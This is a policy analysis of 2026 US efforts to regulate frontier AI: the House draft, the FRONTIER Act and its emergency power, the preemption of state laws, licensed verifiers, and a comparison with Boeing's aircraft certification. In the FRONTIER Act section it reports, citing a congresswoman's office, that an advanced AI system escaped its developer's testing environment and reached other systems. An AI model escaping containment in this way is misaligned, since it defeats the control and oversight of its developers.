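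Because both halves would have expired together, industry could not have kept its relief after the safety duties lapsed, the way the Bell companies kept theirs when the rule separating their long-distance businesses ran out. But CAISI's authority would have expired too, so the government might have lost its new experts just as they became useful. Verifiers would also have had little reason to hire staff for a market that might last only two years.

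### Who opposed the draft

Safety groups mostly objected to the preemption. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called it a "generational mistake", Roll Call reported. His group had begun running advertisements against preemption in Trahan's home state days before she released the draft. The Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control but did not think the federal duties justified overriding the states.

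A House Democratic commission on AI said the draft "does not meet the enormity" of the problem, according to McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026). NetChoice, which represents technology companies, generally supported the effort but disliked what it called an "aggressive auditing regime". Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) noted that the White House had been sceptical of strict requirements on companies.

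The sponsors therefore lacked strong support from either party's leaders. Many observers expected the draft to die in committee, according to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*. Bullock thought the draft was the best federal plan for frontier AI so far but opposed passing it as written because of the preemption.

The White House favoured a different trade, offering to support federal laws on child safety and people's likenesses in exchange for preemption. This might have met the objections Blackburn had raised in 2025. But it offered little to people worried about cyberattacks or loss of control, because a law against fake videos of singers, for example, would not require anyone to test a frontier model. The blocs in this negotiation wanted different kinds of safety, so an offer could win one bloc's votes while giving another nothing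 it wanted.

### The export order on Fable 5

On 12 June, eight days after the House draft came out, the administration used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5, a model in the same class as Mythos. Bullock writes that this effectively forced the company to withdraw the model from the public altogether. The administration was worried about the model's cyber capabilities. Less than two weeks earlier, Trump had signed an order setting up voluntary security tests.

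Before the order on Fable 5, the main relief that federal proposals offered AI companies was freedom from state laws. With the order, the federal government took a product off the market at short notice, using powers that Congress had not designed for AI models. A federal law could now also offer companies a hearing and limits on when the government could do this, which would be valuable to them even if the law made the power explicit.

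### The FRONTIER Act

In July, seven weeks after the draft, Obernolte introduced the *FRONTIER Act* in the U.S. House of Representatives as H.R. 9925, with Trahan's support. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post, describes the bill as the core of the June draft without the sections on jobs, cybersecurity and research. The post's guess is that those sections had been included to attract votes.

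The new bill's preemption was much narrower. It would bar states from placing new duties on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and independent verification, or incident reporting. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the kind of law the preemption targeted. States would keep their laws protecting minors and their rules on how people and businesses use AI. This was close to one-to-one preemption. States would lose less authority than under the June draft, but possibly for much longer, because the summary mentions no sunset.

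The duties also depended on how much a company spent on AI as well as its revenue.

| Developer | Threshold over the previous three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Any frontier developer | None beyond training a frontier model | Report on each new model; report incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on developing AI | Safety framework; annual compliance audit |
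| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on developing AI | Ongoing assessment by a licensed verifier |

Each group would also have the duties of those above it in the table. A start-up with $100 million in revenue and $3 billion in spending would have been exempt from the framework requirement in the June draft but would have to meet it under the new bill. A company with $3 billion in revenue over three years would have needed a licensed verifier under the June draft but would now need only an ordinary compliance audit. The Commerce Department could raise the thresholds by regulation, which would release some companies from the duties, but only Congress could lower them to cover smaller ones.

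Under the bill, a new under secretary of commerce for AI security would run the programme instead of CAISI, and would have 180 days to write the most important rules. Under the June draft, a verifier could have lost its licence because a developer ignored its warnings. The bill would let it keep the licence if it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix.

The largest addition was an emergency power for the commerce secretary to suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed only with new findings. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and doing so wilfully would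 be a crime.

This would be the only way any federal official could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill therefore gave the government a stronger safety power and companies some protection from another improvised order like the one on Fable 5. The government might still have been able to use export controls if it gave a different reason.

That same week, one of the country's most advanced AI systems escaped its developer's testing environment and reached other systems, Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office said when the bill came out. The incident helped the sponsors make their case for the bill, which would require developers to report losing control of a model.

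Some critics of the June draft welcomed the changes. In a statement collected by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on independent auditing of AI, called the bill "the strongest ai safety proposal to date", crediting its narrower preemption and auditing provisions. The Foundation for American Innovation singled out the emergency power as unique.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) conditionally accepted narrow preemption, but wanted the government to check developers itself at first because an independent market in private AI assurance did not yet exist. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, relied on private verifiers from the start.

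### A duty of care and a power to block models

The Senate majority leader, John Thune, negotiated with Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat from Minnesota, on the draft that Stan described in September. It would have overridden state laws and imposed a duty of care, which requires a company to take reasonable precautions whatever its plan says. This goes further than a duty to publish and follow a plan, which a company can meet even if its plan is weak. The disadvantage is that nobody knows exactly what is reasonable until a regulator or court decides. The draft's power to block models also differed from the FRONTIER Act's emergency power, which required an imminent catastrophic risk and expired unless the secretary renewed it.

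Thune's involvement mattered because he controlled which bills reached the Senate floor, a power that Obernolte and Trahan, both fairly junior members, did not have. But a bill needed 60 votes in the Senate, and the talks had not produced a law by the November elections.

### The voluntary Accord

On 29 September 2026, during these talks, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. The accord is a set of voluntary commitments, and "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls were due by the end of January 2027.

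Like the safety half of the FRONTIER Act, the Accord uses outside auditors, but it does not override any state law. Its commitments are voluntary, so a company that breaks them may be embarrassed but does not face a penalty of $1 million a day.

The Accord could make a later bargain easier or harder to reach. Companies that have already paid for auditors may be more willing to accept a law requiring them, but opponents of legislation can cite the Accord as a reason to wait. The Accord will be easier to judge once the auditors have started work and the public can see whether they publish anything.

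### The midterms and Trahan's November revision

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. In the outgoing Congress, supporters of preemption needed some Democratic votes in the Senate. From January, they will need Democratic leaders to schedule any vote. But Democrats can't enact safety duties alone, because Trump can veto a bill and they would need two-thirds of both houses to override him.

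Trahan's revision that month would change the federal standard from a maximum to a minimum. Illinois could keep its audits if they were stricter than the federal ones, and another state could respond to a new risk without waiting for Congress.

The revision would remove safety groups' main objection, but also most of what companies would gain. Companies would still have to follow any state law stricter than the federal floor, so unless they got something else in return, the revision would be closer to an ordinary safety law than to a bargain. They might accept it for other reasons, such as limits on federal emergency orders or a wish to make less careful rivals spend more on safety. Another proposal for federal rules, the SAFE AI Act, was only an outline.

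### A similar trade in the European Union

The European Union also loosened some AI rules and tightened others during this period. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that would delay parts of the EU's 2024 AI Act. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states reached a deal on the AI changes in May 2026. They agreed to postpone duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that help to choose job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027, and duties on AI built into products such as machinery from August 2027 to August 2028. They also agreed to ban AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, and they left in place the main duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. The AI Act already gave companies one set of rules across the member states, and the relief in the deal was a delay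 of 12 to 16 months in the safety duties themselves.

### The position in December 2026

Bills that the old Congress does not pass by early January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to introduce them again.

| Offer | Relief | Duty | Enforcement and sunset | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, May 2025 | Block on most state AI laws | None | Ten-year limit | Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 |
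| Blackburn–Cruz compromise, June 2025 | Similar block, with exemptions for some child-safety and likeness laws | None | States could lose new broadband money; five-year limit | Collapsed in a day |
| Executive order, December 2025 | Lawsuits and funding pressure against state laws | None | Justice and Commerce Departments; no sunset | Signed, but could not itself cancel state laws |
| White House offers, 2026 | Override of state laws on AI development | Federal child-safety and likeness laws | No new AI regulator | Not enacted |
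| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Override of state laws on model development | Frameworks, incident reports and audits twice a year | Up to $1 million a day; states can sue; both halves end after three years | FRONTIER Act took over its core |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Override of new state duties on three subjects; limits on federal emergency orders | Frameworks, incident reports, audits and assessments | Up to $1 million a day, or $10 million for breaking an emergency order; summary mentions no sunset | Introduced but not enacted |
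| Senate draft, September 2026 | Override of state AI laws | Duty of care | Federal power to block unsafe models | Not enacted |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | None from state laws | Internal safety teams and outside auditors | Voluntary | Auditors due by 31 December |
| Trahan's revision, November 2026 | Little, because states could go further | National minimum standard | States could enforce stricter laws of their own | Not enacted |

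## The argument for a frontier AI bargain, premise by premise

A federal bargain on frontier AI makes sense only if five things are true:

1. Developers want something that only Congress can give them.
2. People who want federal safety duties can't get them without giving something up.
3. The duties would make frontier AI noticeably safer.
4. Companies and the government would carry the duties out.
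5. The loss of state law has a limit that everyone can see in advance.

Someone who was 80 per cent sure of each premise, and treated them as independent, would be only 33 per cent sure that all five were true. In practice the premises interact. For example, displacing more state law makes a bill more attractive to developers, but it means the public gives up more.

### What only Congress can offer

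The Trump administration has tried to discourage state AI laws without going through Congress. It threatened lawsuits and funding cuts, and it also directly pressured Republican allies in states such as Florida and Utah, according to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026). Illinois still passed its frontier law seven months after Trump's order.

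Lawsuits could do more, but the administration would have to win them. A state law isn't unconstitutional just because it burdens companies elsewhere. In *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in tight pens, although nearly all the farms affected were in other states. Jung argued in June 2026 that preempting state AI laws would take a bipartisan compromise even with all three branches of the federal government involved.

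It is less clear how much developers would gain. The California, New York and Illinois laws are so similar that displacing them would save a large company little, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the Illinois one. The main benefit would be protection from laws that states haven't passed yet.

Companies can also get some of what they want from the executive branch without giving up anything in return. CSIS reports that by June 2026, CAISI had agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI to test their models before release. A developer that wants to be seen cooperating with the government can sign one of these agreements, or the White House Accord, without any new law.

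But a voluntary agreement gives a company no protection from the government. Anthropic already had one when the administration forced it to withdraw Fable 5. In September, Trahan called the existing federal approach "ad hoc, opaque and blunt" (Whitford, 2026, *Trahan makes post-recess push for frontier AI bill in US House*). A president could promise to be more predictable but couldn't bind the next one. Congress can, so the July bill's limits on emergency orders offer developers protection they can't get elsewhere.

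### Could the safety side get the duties for free?

Three states passed frontier safety laws in ten months without giving developers anything in return. The public also seems to favour regulation. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80 per cent of Americans wanted rules on AI safety and data security even if they slowed development. In June 2026, more than 200 state legislators, split almost evenly between the parties, asked Congress to drop preemption from Trahan's plan, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). Axios expected a Democratic House to work from the party's own AI framework, not necessarily from her bipartisan deal.

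Democrats are about to control Congress, but they still have reason to make concessions in exchange for safety rules, mainly because Trump can veto legislation, as Londono (2026) pointed out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*. Overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member voted. Trump is due to remain president until January 2029, so a law he opposes is probably at least two years away.

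Whether two years is too long depends on how fast AI improves. Bullock thinks AI could have extremely serious national security implications within ten years, and possibly within two. The federal government would then have to act, and it can't build the necessary expertise in a few months. Someone who expects slower progress has less reason to give something up for an early start.

State successes also have limits. CSIS found that the strictest state proposals failed, while the more modest ones that became law mostly matched what companies already did. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down. New York removed compulsory outside evaluation from the RAISE Act after fierce opposition, and California added a similar requirement to SB 53 and later removed it. Illinois did make audits compulsory, so states may still be able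 to go further.

Polls are weaker evidence than they look, because they don't measure how many people would change their vote over AI audits. A legislator can ignore a large majority that doesn't care much about the subject.

The safety side will probably have to give Trump something to get safety duties into law before 2029, but it isn't obvious that this must be preemption of state AI laws. Democrats could put the duties in a spending or defence bill that Trump wanted to sign, much as Congress added drug-safety powers to the user-fee renewal in 2007, and whatever he demanded in return might have nothing to do with state AI laws. He could also come to want the duties himself, since his administration briefly considered licensing frontier models after Anthropic announced Mythos.

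### Are the duties worth having?

Bullock's case for federal duties rests largely on who would write the detailed rules. Illinois requires an audit, but the developer chooses and pays the auditor. Bullock expects auditors to compete for customers by causing them as little trouble as possible. The June draft would have required CAISI to write rules on auditors' conflicts of interest, funding and licences, and on what an audit must cover. It would also have let the Commerce Department set a minimum standard of quality for the safety documents that companies publish.

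The July bill keeps most of these powers and gives them to the new under secretary. It also shortens the deadline for reporting a critical safety incident from 15 days to 72 hours, according to the House text.

Safety rules are of limited use if the officials in charge don't want to apply them. Bullock notes that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, has generally been sceptical of concerns about AI safety. But Bullock thinks the legal powers would still be worth having, because a later incident might persuade the administration to use them.

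ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* raises the more basic objection that the bill would still let developers decide whether a risky model's benefits outweigh its dangers, although they have a strong incentive to release it.

Suppose a developer expects a model to bring $10 billion in benefits and puts the chance of a $1 trillion disaster at 0.1 per cent. The expected damage is $1 billion, so the model passes. A verifier who put the chance at 2 per cent would calculate expected damage of $20 billion and conclude that the model fails. The developer could release the model anyway, unless the commerce secretary found an imminent catastrophic risk and issued an emergency order.

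The July bill also leaves unclear what happens if the largest developers ignore their verifiers' recommendations. A developer has 14 days to tell its verifier what it has done, or intends to do, about them. It can face a penalty for failing to reply or for misleading the government, but the bill's list of violations doesn't include failing to fix the problem. The under secretary must write rules on when a fix is compulsory, but a court might still object to a penalty that Congress didn't clearly authorise. Bullock had the same concern about the June draft.

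Whistleblowers could help expose problems that a verifier misses. Bullock prefers the model in Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger even if no one has broken the law. The June draft's narrower protection added little to existing state laws, including California's. ARI says the July bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations of its own rules.

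These gaps are serious, but the bill has to be compared with something Congress or the states might pass. None of the three state frontier laws lets an official block a release, so ARI's complaint applies to them too. Bullock, who had opposed the June draft as written, called the July bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", according to *What They're Saying*, from Lori Trahan's office. The federal duties look better on paper than the current state ones, though a clear penalty for ignoring a verifier would make them much stronger.

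### Would anyone carry them out?

ARI's main practical objection is that the July bill would displace state laws immediately, while a market of private verifiers would take years to develop. After Congress made a similar trade on food labeling, shoppers waited more than five years for a federal label.

The wait would be different for each duty.

| Duty in the July bill | When it would start |
|---|---|
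| Rules on safety frameworks and verifier licences | Due 180 days after the bill becomes law |
| Safety frameworks and ordinary compliance audits | Within a year |
| Verifiers for the very largest developers | Within a year of the first verifier with spare capacity getting a licence |
| First report from a verifier | Within six months of starting work, if it reports at the slowest permitted pace |

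If the licensing rules come out on time and the first verifier gets its licence six months later, the largest developers would have until the end of the second year to hire one, and the first report might arrive six months after that. If the rules were 508 days late, the average overrun mentioned earlier for significant agency actions, the first report might not arrive for almost four years. The bill also sets no final date, so if the under secretary never licensed a verifier, the duty to hire one would never begin.

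The framework and audit duties are safer because Congress would impose them directly, whether or not the agency finished its rules. But if the bill became law in July 2027, California's framework requirement could lapse for up to a year before the federal one replaced it. Companies would probably leave their frameworks online in the meantime, but nobody could fine them for breaking one. AVERI, the auditing group, supports the bill but wants state laws to remain until their federal replacements are ready.

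Funding is another problem. The June draft would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI. The July bill would charge large developers a registration fee, but only enough to cover the cost of registration. The summary from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office mentions no other funding for the new under secretary, who would have to write three sets of rules in 180 days.

### What happened when Boeing certified its own aircraft

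For decades, the FAA has relied on manufacturers' employees to help certify aircraft. In 2005 it created a system that lets an approved company choose and manage the employees who do this work on the government's behalf. By the time of the 737 MAX, about 1,500 Boeing employees worked in the company's certification unit, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them.

Boeing's engineers know its aircraft better than a small government office could. This arrangement also lets the FAA concentrate on whatever is new or dangerous, provided it knows which parts those are.

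Boeing gave the 737 MAX new software, called MCAS, that could push the nose down automatically. MCAS acted on readings from a single sensor at a time. During development, Boeing raised the amount the software could move the tail's stabiliser in one go from 0.6 degrees to 2.5. Some of the FAA officials evaluating the aircraft didn't know about the change. The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017.

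In October 2018, Congress passed a law that encouraged the FAA to delegate more work to manufacturers. The House approved it by 398 votes to 23 and the Senate by 93 to 6. Twenty-four days after Trump signed it, a 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia when a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS. Another crashed in Ethiopia the following March. The two accidents killed 346 people.

In 2018, Congress extended delegation by a huge majority while the system was failing. That law didn't cause the crashes, because the FAA had already certified the aircraft.

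In 2020 the House transportation committee's Democratic staff published the results of an 18-month investigation. They described a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39 per cent of respondents who did certification work said they had felt undue pressure. They also found that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own experts after Boeing objected. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had misled the FAA about MCAS, and agreed to pay $2.5 billion in penalties and compensation.

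In January 2020, a committee of outside experts appointed by the transportation secretary concluded that the delegation system was sound and recommended improving it. Boeing might have deceived even a larger government office, but the FAA would have had a better chance of noticing if it had employed more engineers.

Congress changed course in December 2020 with a law that requires the FAA to approve the individual employees who do certification work. The FAA also can't delegate the review of certain critical features until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react. The law created penalties for managers who interfere with certification staff and protected whistleblowers at manufacturers. An expert panel required by the law reported in 2024 that Boeing had reorganised its certification unit but that managers could still retaliate against its staff, for example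 through pay decisions.

The 2020 law is also evidence against the premise that safety duties always require concessions to industry. Congress tightened certification in a spending bill without giving manufacturers comparable relief. But it did so only after two crashes, and AI developers might not get a second chance after a catastrophe.

AI verifiers would be more independent than Boeing's certification staff, because they would work for separate companies with government licences. The under secretary could order a second assessment to check a verifier's findings, and the Government Accountability Office would report each year on whether verifiers were independent of the industry. But each developer would still choose and pay its own verifier. A verifier with three clients of equal size could lose a third of its income by offending one of them.

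The July bill would also remove a reason for verifiers to be careful. Bullock thought that under the Illinois law, only the uncertain threat of lawsuits after an accident would discourage developers from hiring a lenient auditor. The bill would protect verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. A verifier could still lose its licence for approving a model with inadequate protections. That might be a better deterrent than a lawsuit, but it would work only if the under secretary had enough engineers to recognise a bad assessment before an accident exposed it.

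### How much state law would go?

The June draft would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. People disagreed about which laws this phrase covered. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) said it could displace the three state frontier laws, while the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* said the draft would leave California's and Illinois's in place. Trahan's office had said it would replace them.

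Bullock writes that no existing preemption law uses the phrase, so a court would have to compare it with similar wording. Laws that displace anything "relating to" a subject are broader, because they can cover state laws only indirectly connected to it. The federal law on spam email, which displaces state laws that "expressly" regulate commercial email, is narrower, because a court looks mainly at the state law's text.

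Bullock expects courts to ask what a state law does in practice. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), federal law barred California from regulating how slaughterhouses operated, but the state had tried to ban the sale of meat from pigs that couldn't walk. The Supreme Court rejected the sales ban because it worked as an order to slaughterhouses. Otherwise, a state could have imposed any rule on slaughterhouses by banning the sale of meat produced in another way.

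A similar problem could arise with a state law against chatbots that encourage children to harm themselves. If a company could comply by filtering the chatbot's answers, a court might say the law regulated use and let it stand. But if the only realistic way to comply was to retrain the model, the law would look more like regulation of development. The law's classification might change as filters improved.

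The draft's broad definition of development included choosing training goals, changing a model's weights and deciding whether the model was safe enough to release. On Bullock's reading, the effects would have gone well beyond frontier safety.

| State measure | What it covers | Likely effect of the June draft |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, RAISE Act and SB 315 | Catastrophic risks from frontier models | Displaced, with similar federal duties in their place |
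| Texas's TRAIGA | Includes a ban on developing AI intended to produce child sexual abuse material or illegal deepfakes | Almost certainly displaced, at least in part |
| California's AB 2013 | Summaries of training data | Almost certainly displaced |
| Colorado's SB 189 | Lighter replacement for the state's law on algorithmic bias | Almost certainly displaced, at least in part |
| Some California privacy regulations | Automated decisions | Almost certainly displaced |
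| Idaho's Conversational AI Safety Act and similar laws | Chatbot safety for children | Uncertain |

Bullock considers the loss of future state laws more important. As AI becomes more capable and its risks become harder to deny, states may pass laws in 2027, 2028 and 2029 that would have been politically impossible in 2026. State laws have also been much easier to pass than federal ones, so a weak federal law could stay in force long after it was out of date.

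The length of the preemption therefore matters a lot. If there were a 30 per cent chance each year that some state would pass a much stronger frontier law, the chance of at least one such law would be about 66 per cent over three years and about 97 per cent over ten. One state's law could change what developers do nationwide, because they are unlikely to train a separate model for each state. The June draft's preemption would have expired after three years, but ARI says the July bill's preemption has no end date.

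Supporters can reply that, under the July bill, the under secretary must review the minimum requirements for safety frameworks every year and can strengthen them without Congress. That is an advantage over a fixed federal standard. But a different under secretary could also weaken the requirements, and states could then do nothing about it.

### One-to-one preemption

One-to-one preemption limits the loss because it displaces only the state duties that federal law replaces. Bullock called this "a very reasonable compromise" and thought it would win over or neutralise many opponents of the June draft, including child-safety groups. It makes little sense to ask those groups to give up their laws for a bill about catastrophic risk.

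The July bill comes close, and some critics changed their minds. According to Lori Trahan's office, Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group that had criticised the June draft, backed the new version. The bill preempts state law only on transparency, audits and incident reporting, so a state could probably still require developers to buy insurance or meet a security standard.

The summary says that states couldn't impose "new substantive obligations" on these subjects, but it also says that the clause targets laws such as SB 53, which already exists. A court would have to decide whether "new" means imposed after the federal law passes or imposed in addition to the federal duties. ARI also worries that the wording could apply to laws protecting patients and consumers from unsafe AI.

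The match is also by subject rather than by company. Suppose a frontier developer has $600 million in annual revenue and has spent $800 million on AI over three years. California requires it to publish a safety framework because its revenue is above $500 million, but the July bill doesn't because the company's AI spending is below $1 billion. If the federal law displaced California's, the company would no longer have to publish a framework. Congress could fix this by letting states keep their rules for any company that the matching federal duty doesn't cover.

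### The July bill and the November revision

Trahan's November revision would make the federal standard a floor that states could exceed. The comparison of the two versions below assumes that the other terms stay the same.

| Premise | July bill | November revision |
|---|---|---|
| Developers want what Congress is offering | Fewer state rules and limits on emergency orders | Mainly the limits on emergency orders |
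| The duties have a price | Pays with state powers on three subjects | Assumes that a much smaller payment is enough |
| The duties are worth having | Better than state laws on paper, with gaps in enforcement | The same, but states could fill the gaps |
| Someone carries them out | State duties could end years before verifiers report | State duties continue during any delay |
| The loss has a limit | Narrow in subject but permanent | Almost no loss |

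The November version is clearly better for people who want safety rules, if it can pass. It largely solves the timing problem, because a late federal rule would leave state law in force. But it offers the industry much less. The press release from Jay Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), presented a uniform national standard as a central purpose of the July bill, and a floor wouldn't provide one.

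The July bill had three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, which suggests that some Republicans would accept narrow preemption. It is unclear whether they would accept a bill with no preemption. Even the July version was still in a House committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

Some developers might support a floor anyway, to make less careful rivals catch up or to get the limits on emergency orders. In the earlier three-bloc example, a duty left the industry 2 worse off, so these benefits would have to be worth more than 2.

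They are probably worth less to companies that aren't close to the frontier, or that trust the current administration not to restrict their models. Trade groups that mainly want relief from state laws would have almost no reason to support the bill. Trump would also have little reason to sign it unless he wanted the safety duties or got something else in return.

A compromise could keep state duties until the matching federal ones were working, then displace them for a fixed period. Congress could also apply the relief company by company, exempting a developer from a state audit only after a licensed verifier had found its precautions adequate. This would work like the checklist in the telephone bargain. Developers would then have a reason to help set up the verification system quickly, but also to look for a lenient verifier.

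A federal floor could also reduce duplicate rules if states agreed to treat compliance with it as compliance with their own rules, as California's incident-reporting rule already allows. If states did the same for frameworks and audits, developers could follow one set of rules in most of the country without preemption. Developers would then benefit from a federal standard strict enough for the states to accept.
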